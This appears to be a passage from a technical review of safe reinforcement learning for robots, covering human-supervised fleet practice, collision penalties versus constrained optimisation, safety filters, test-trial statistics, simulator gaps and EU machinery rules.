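Human help accounted for most of the improvement. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3% over the five tasks, corrections raised it to 81.0%, and fleet practice to 97.3%. The last few points are usually the hardest to gain, so fleet practice may matter more than the size of its gain suggests.

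Fleet size also affected the results. With only eight robots, the policies for packaging and stool assembly ended up worse than they started. Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the fleet size, so larger fleets collected more data. The study therefore can't separate the effect of more data from that of more varied robots.

The new method beat RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points, even though RECAP also used further human corrections. But Yu and colleagues ran RECAP for only one round, and Physical Intelligence's box-assembly robots needed a second round before their output improved.

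### What people still have to do

| Study | Starting skill | Reward | People's work during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Simulator | Formula based mainly on progress | Resets, watching for danger |
| Amin and colleagues | Demonstrations | Person's label | Labels, resets, corrections |
| Dong and colleagues | Demonstrations | Rule or trained classifier | No corrections |
| Wang and colleagues | Demonstrations and stored attempts | 1 point for success | Corrections |
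| Yu and colleagues | Demonstrations and corrections | Person's label | Labels, resets, watching for danger |

The 96 robots practised from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and made 9,834 attempts. People had to judge and reset about 24 attempts a minute, which at 20 seconds each would add up to about 55 hours of work that day. They also had to deal with 30 hardware faults, which affected 22 of the robots, but the software kept the others running, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time.

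In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat human labour as the main bottleneck and have two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets scenes and calls for help when a robot is in trouble. The other then takes over from a remote-control station. A trained network cuts the recordings into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, so that the policy doesn't learn to imitate its own mistakes. On four tasks, the robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before.

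Human corrections can be poor examples. *π∗0.6* treats every correction as a good action, which is reasonable when an operator can control the arms smoothly. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid with five-fingered hands, where even skilled operators hesitated or pulled back after taking over. Imitating their corrections directly produced a worse policy than imitating the original demonstrations alone. The paper's method marks the point where the operator starts making steady progress and applies a penalty there, so the fumbling before it gets a low value. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

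Software can take over some of the labelling. Zhai and colleagues use a trained network to detect when a task is finished. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work by Ghasemipour and colleagues, in which a network predicted how many steps were left in a task. Its predictions supplied both the reward and the success detector, and a fleet of robots could practise with little supervision. But a camera-based detector can make the same mistakes as the models that judge success from images in simulation, and training would then reinforce failures on the real robot.

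### When a single failure is too many

For folding shirts or packing phones, these methods greatly reduce both obstacles. Nobody has to simulate cloth or cardboard, and the reward is a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded rather than a long formula. Someone still has to define success, but that is easier than choosing 25 weights.

A robot that learns on real hardware has to fail during training. The 9,834 attempts at packaging a phone would include about 160 failures at the final policy's failure rate and about 2,000 at the starting policy's rate. These failures are acceptable when the result is a misplaced charger.

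Rare accidents are a harder problem, because a success label contains very little information about them. Suppose the tray robot has two ways of carrying soup and uses them equally often. One always delivers the soup, and the other does too except for one trip in 1,000, when it spills the soup on a guest. The safer way then accounts for 50.025% of the successful trips, so a robot that imitates its successes will hardly change how often it uses each way. A penalty for failure helps only if it is large enough. With RECAP's reward and C = 1,000, the spills lower the riskier way's score by an average of about 1 point per trip, so it would still score higher if it took two fewer steps.

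Human supervisors can prevent some accidents, but they need time to react. If a supervisor takes one second to stop the tray robot, it travels another half a metre. A supervisor watching twelve robots may take longer.

A spill that happens once in 1,000 trips would probably not show up in 120 test trials. In a practice run as long as the 96-robot one, it would happen about ten times. The robot would need those ten spills as examples to learn from, but each would have burned a guest. For tasks like this, robots still have to practice the dangerous part in a simulator or away from people.

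## Setting safety limits and showing they hold

Wherever a robot practises, its designer has to state how much harm is acceptable. Most rewards express this as a penalty for harm, but a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, so the robot can get a higher total reward by causing harm than by avoiding it.

### What a penalty buys

Suppose the tray robot can reach a table by two routes. The direct route, between the diners, takes 20 seconds, and the route along the wall takes 30. The robot loses 0.01 points per second and 10 points for touching somebody, and it still completes its delivery after a collision. The direct route saves 0.1 points per trip, so it scores higher as long as it causes less than one extra collision per 100 trips.

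The owner then complains that the food arrives cold, and the designer doubles the time penalty to 0.02 points per second. The direct route now saves 0.2 points, which offsets the penalty for up to one collision per 50 trips. The robot can therefore hit twice as many diners as before without scoring worse on the direct route, although nobody changed the collision penalty or decided to allow more collisions.

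The accepted risk also depends on the floor plan. In a larger room where the wall route takes an extra 60 seconds, the original weights make the direct route worthwhile at up to 6 collisions per 100 trips. Knox and colleagues calculated accepted crash rates of this kind for published driving rewards. To keep the accepted risk at one collision per 10,000 trips, the designer would have to recalculate the penalty after every change to the other weights or the building.

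### Stating the limit separately

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the harm out of the reward. The robot receives a second number at each step, the cost, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. A designer can set separate limits for collisions, motor torque and joint speed, each in its own units. Doubling the time penalty no longer changes the acceptable number of collisions.

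The usual way to solve this problem uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is a price that the algorithm adjusts by itself:

1. Run the current policy and measure its return and its cost.
2. Change the policy to increase J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). While λ stays fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.
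4. Repeat.

Suppose the direct route causes a collision on one trip in 200, the wall route causes none, and the limit is one in 1,000. With α = 1,000, λ rises by 1,000 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 4 in every round that the robot uses the direct route. At the original time penalty, the wall route scores higher once λ passes 0.1/0.005 = 20, so the robot switches. Its collision rate is then zero, and λ falls by 1 per round until the direct route scores higher again. In the long run, the robot spends one round in five on the direct route and averages one collision per 1,000 trips.

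The average meets the limit, but the policy used in each direct round exceeds it fivefold. If training stops in one of those rounds, the finished robot will also exceed the limit fivefold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such oscillations and frequent violations as a general weakness of multiplier methods in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They adjust the multiplier with a technique from control engineering and report up to 74% fewer violations.

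Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, reduce the oscillation by adding a penalty that grows with the square of any excess cost and by making λ respond to how fast the cost is changing as well as to its size. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with limits on joint position, speed and torque. The position limit allowed joints to stray more than 0.5 radians from their normal position in at most 1% of steps. The rate was 8.3% with ordinary training and 0.84% with the constrained method, which also earned slightly more reward. But the result depended on the random seed, which fixes the chance events in training. The policies met all three limits when averaged over five seeds, but two of the five clearly broke at least one limit and a third was borderline.

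### What the limit leaves open

In the two-route example, the best policy that meets the limit picks the direct route at random on one trip in five. The robot uses its whole allowance because leaving some unused earns no extra reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit on expected cost can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. It mentions variants that limit the expected cost at each step or consider the worst outcomes instead of the average. Setting d to zero would forbid collisions, but the algorithm still estimates the cost from a finite number of attempts, and a rare collision may not occur in any of them.

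The robot also normally stays within the limit only at the end of training, if at all. The multiplier rises after the robot exceeds the limit, so the algorithm needs collisions to learn how heavily to penalize them, which is another reason to train in a simulator.

A constraint limits only what its cost measures. Ding and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, using a constraint that allowed contact force above 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of steps. The constraint did not limit how far the force could go above 15 newtons. On the real arm, the policy succeeded in 80% of 20 tests, compared with 30% for ordinary training. The average peak force in successful tests was 28.7 newtons, compared with 53.4 for ordinary training, and it fell to 21.5 when λ also responded to changes in cost.

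The constraint clearly helped, but all these averages are above 15 newtons. Any step over the threshold had a cost of 1, whether the force was 16 newtons or 160, so the constraint limited only how often the arm pressed too hard. Ding and colleagues call such constraints soft. They add that performance on the real robot depends heavily on an accurate simulator because they did no further training on the hardware.

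### Making the penalty large enough

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take the opposite approach. They keep a single reward and make the penalty so large that no task reward can pay for an accident. Their formula for the size of the penalty is, in most cases,

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to end an attempt. C measures how much the robot's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

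The numerator is the most reward a policy could gain by taking a risk, and C is the least extra risk it could take in exchange. If the penalty is larger than this ratio, the extra reward never makes up for the extra risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the best policy then has the lowest possible chance of an accident, whatever the task rewards are.

The formula can give a far larger penalty than a task needs. If a collision ended the tray robot's trip, the two routes would give D = 300 steps and C = 0.005, and the rewards would range from about 0 to 1 per step. The penalty would then be about 60,000 points, although about 20 are enough to make the robot choose the wall route. The paper also states that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy, but this example and one of the paper's own tests, on a problem with four states, contradict that.

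Penalties that are too large slow learning, and D and C are hard to measure. The practical algorithm instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest values the robot has estimated so far to set the penalty. In a simulated navigation task, it failed much less often than two constrained methods whose cost limit was zero, though it earned less reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot.

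Their theory covers only accidents that end the attempt and treats them all as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. The owner may also not want the lowest possible risk. If the tray robot can end an attempt safely by waiting for the time limit, and every delivery carries some risk, the safest policy is to stay in the kitchen. A constraint that allows a small risk would let it deliver.

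### Overriding dangerous actions

A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action is safe only if the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely afterwards. For example, at 1.25 metres per second on the better floor, the tray robot needs 10 centimetres to stop. If it is 5 centimetres from a diner at that speed, no command can prevent a collision, so the filter has to act while the robot is still at least 10 centimetres away.

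Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter does not lower the performance a robot can eventually reach, although many engineers expect filters to hold back learning. Such a filter leaves everything a safe policy could do unchanged and lets nothing unsafe through, so the best safe behaviour remains available and no unsafe behaviour can score higher. The robot can therefore treat the filter as part of its surroundings and learn safely from its ordinary reward. In simulated tests, there were no safety violations during training, and the final policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

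The proof requires every attempt to start in a safe state and the physics to stay the same. The perfect filter is the hardest requirement to meet, because its designer has to know every state from which the robot can recover, and in a restaurant those states depend on what the diners do next.

One common kind of filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the robot is within a limit and zero at the limit. For a speed limit, this can be the unused speed, v_max − v. The filter then requires

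acceleration ≤ k(v_max − v)

With a limit of 1 metre per second and k = 5 per second, a robot moving at 0.9 metres per second is allowed to accelerate at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. At the limit, it is not allowed to accelerate at all. The filter has many such conditions and picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies them all.

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a filter of this kind on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. They also calculated that if the real acceleration differs from the filter's prediction by at most δ, the robot can exceed its speed limit by at most δ/k. With k = 5 and δ = 0.2 metres per second squared, the excess is at most 4 centimetres per second.

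The walking policy was trained with a method that tends to end an attempt when the robot breaks a limit. Muraccioli and colleagues compared the policy alone with the policy plus each of two versions of the filter, one that changes the motor torques as little as possible and one that does the same for the accelerations. Each setup ran for about a minute on the robot. The table shows limit violations per second.

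| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, least change in torque | Filter, least change in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Almost all of the improvement was in keeping torque within its limits. The policy had been trained to respect those limits but still broke them about nine times a second, which is good evidence for checking commands on the robot as well as during training. Compliance with the joint speed limits hardly improved with one version of the filter and got worse with the other.

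A filter, like a constraint, enforces only the limits it is given. In simulated tests with aggressive speed commands, the unfiltered robot typically lasted 2.59 seconds before it exceeded a joint limit or hit itself. With the filter, it typically lasted about 3 seconds, and every attempt ended in a fall. On uneven ground, sometimes no command could satisfy all the limits, and the guarantee then no longer applied.

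### When no action is safe

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a filter for that situation. They train one network to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best to limit harm afterwards. A second network changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm at zero or below. If no command achieves this, the second network looks for the one with the least predicted harm.

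Over 4,096 simulated runs, a learned filter kept a walking Unitree G1 humanoid out of zones that stood for people 99.95% of the time, compared with 80.37% without a filter. The robot still earned 97% of the reward. A simpler filter based on a control barrier function could be equally safe, but the robot then earned 8% to 11% less reward than with the learned filter.

In a harder test, each run began with a push to the robot. Without a filter, it stayed out of the zones in 22% of runs. With the learned filter, it stayed out in 85%, often by giving up its balance and falling away from the person. The simpler filter kept it out almost as often. In a test with boxes in place of a person, a real G1 recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues did not measure failure rates on the real robot, and they state that their learned filter has no formal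 guarantee.

The policy needs to train with its safety filter. On a simulated car task, the average return was 19.2 for a policy trained with the filter and 9.0 for one trained without it, because the second policy had not adapted to the filter's corrections. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the filter only during training, so that the policy itself learns to stay within the limits. A real G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Running without the filter makes the finished robot simpler, but it removes the last check on the policy's commands in situations that training missed.

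### How many clean trials are enough

If a robot fails each trial with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For more than a few dozen trials, this bound is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one trial a minute |
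|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 20 minutes |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours |

Yu and colleagues tested each policy their fleet produced 120 times, but a policy that passed every test could still fail as often as once in 40 attempts. To show that the tray robot hits somebody on fewer than one trip in 10,000, its designer needs about 30,000 deliveries without a collision, which would take more than 60 eight-hour days. If there is one collision during testing, the number of deliveries needed rises to about 47,000.

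These figures are also valid only if the trials resemble the robot's real work and its policy stays fixed. A clean record on quiet Tuesday afternoons is weak evidence of safety on busy Saturday nights. If the robot keeps learning, an update on the last day could make the first 29,000 deliveries irrelevant.

Counting events that are more common than accidents can give more information from fewer trials. Knox and colleagues describe how California required developers of self-driving cars to report how often the automation switched off or a safety driver took over. Such events are frequent enough to measure, but the count doesn't reflect how difficult the driving was or how serious the avoided accident would have been. It also depends on the safety drivers, since a cautious driver who takes over early raises the count while preventing collisions.

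Engineers can also stage dangerous situations. Suppose a diner steps into the robot's path on one trip in 100, and collisions happen only then. If the robot avoids a moving dummy 300 times in a row, it probably fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters, and therefore on fewer than one trip in 10,000. Showing this with ordinary trips would take about 30,000 trips without a collision. But staged tests can replace ordinary trips only if engineers know every dangerous situation and how often each one occurs.

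### Why testing returns to the simulator

A simulator that runs 4,096 copies of the restaurant at normal speed completes 30,000 one-minute deliveries in about eight minutes. It can also stage encounters that would be too dangerous with real people. But even a large simulated test has limited precision. The 99.95% that Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to two failures in 4,096 runs, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 650.

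The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the simulator. If simulated diners always step aside, the robot can learn to drive straight at them and still finish 30,000 test deliveries without a collision. The same flaw in the simulator leads to the dangerous behavior and keeps it from causing collisions in testing, so more trials would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

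The H1 humanoid shows how this can happen with an ordinary modelling error. The mass in the manufacturer's description of the robot was wrong by more than 8 kilograms. Muraccioli and colleagues improved the model but could not make it exact, and they used it for both training and the filter. In simulation, both versions of the filter eliminated every violation, but on the real robot, joint-speed violations remained. The researchers attribute these partly to a delay in estimating forces when a foot hits the ground.

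Testing in a different simulator helps, as Singh did with policies trained in a learned model of ANYmal D and then tested in a hand-built one. Two simulators can still share a mistake, particularly about people, so real trials remain necessary to check the assumptions. A few hundred trials can't establish a rate of one in 10,000, but they can reveal a common difference between the simulator and the restaurant, such as diners who don't step aside.

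### What the rules say about learned controllers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). The regulation does not apply to machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories.

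The regulation is strictest about machine learning that performs a *safety function*, which it defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that a third party must assess. Two of them cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures safety functions, either as a separate component or built into a machine.

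Under this wording, a network's role matters as much as the fact that it learned. A learned filter that stops the tray robot before it hits somebody performs a safety function, but a learned policy that only steers the robot may not if a separate conventional system provides the protection. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour", which leaves unclear whether a network that developers train once and then freeze belongs in these categories.

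IBF Solutions, a consultancy, quotes a requirement for robots that continue to learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a change, possibly digital, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that requires new protective measures because it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Learning planned by the manufacturer would fall outside this definition, which makes the original risk assessment more important.

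Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an EU law published on 24 July 2026 amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, certain AI Act obligations will no longer apply to machinery, and the European Commission must adopt supplementary rules.

Technical standards cover more specific hazards. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, covers robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the force of its simulated scratching robot as enough to cause severe pain, citing a 2016 ISO document. To turn a contact-force limit into a training constraint, a designer has to measure the peak force of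 each contact, because a constraint on the share of steps above a threshold, like the one for the gear-fitting arm, would allow an occasional blow of any strength.
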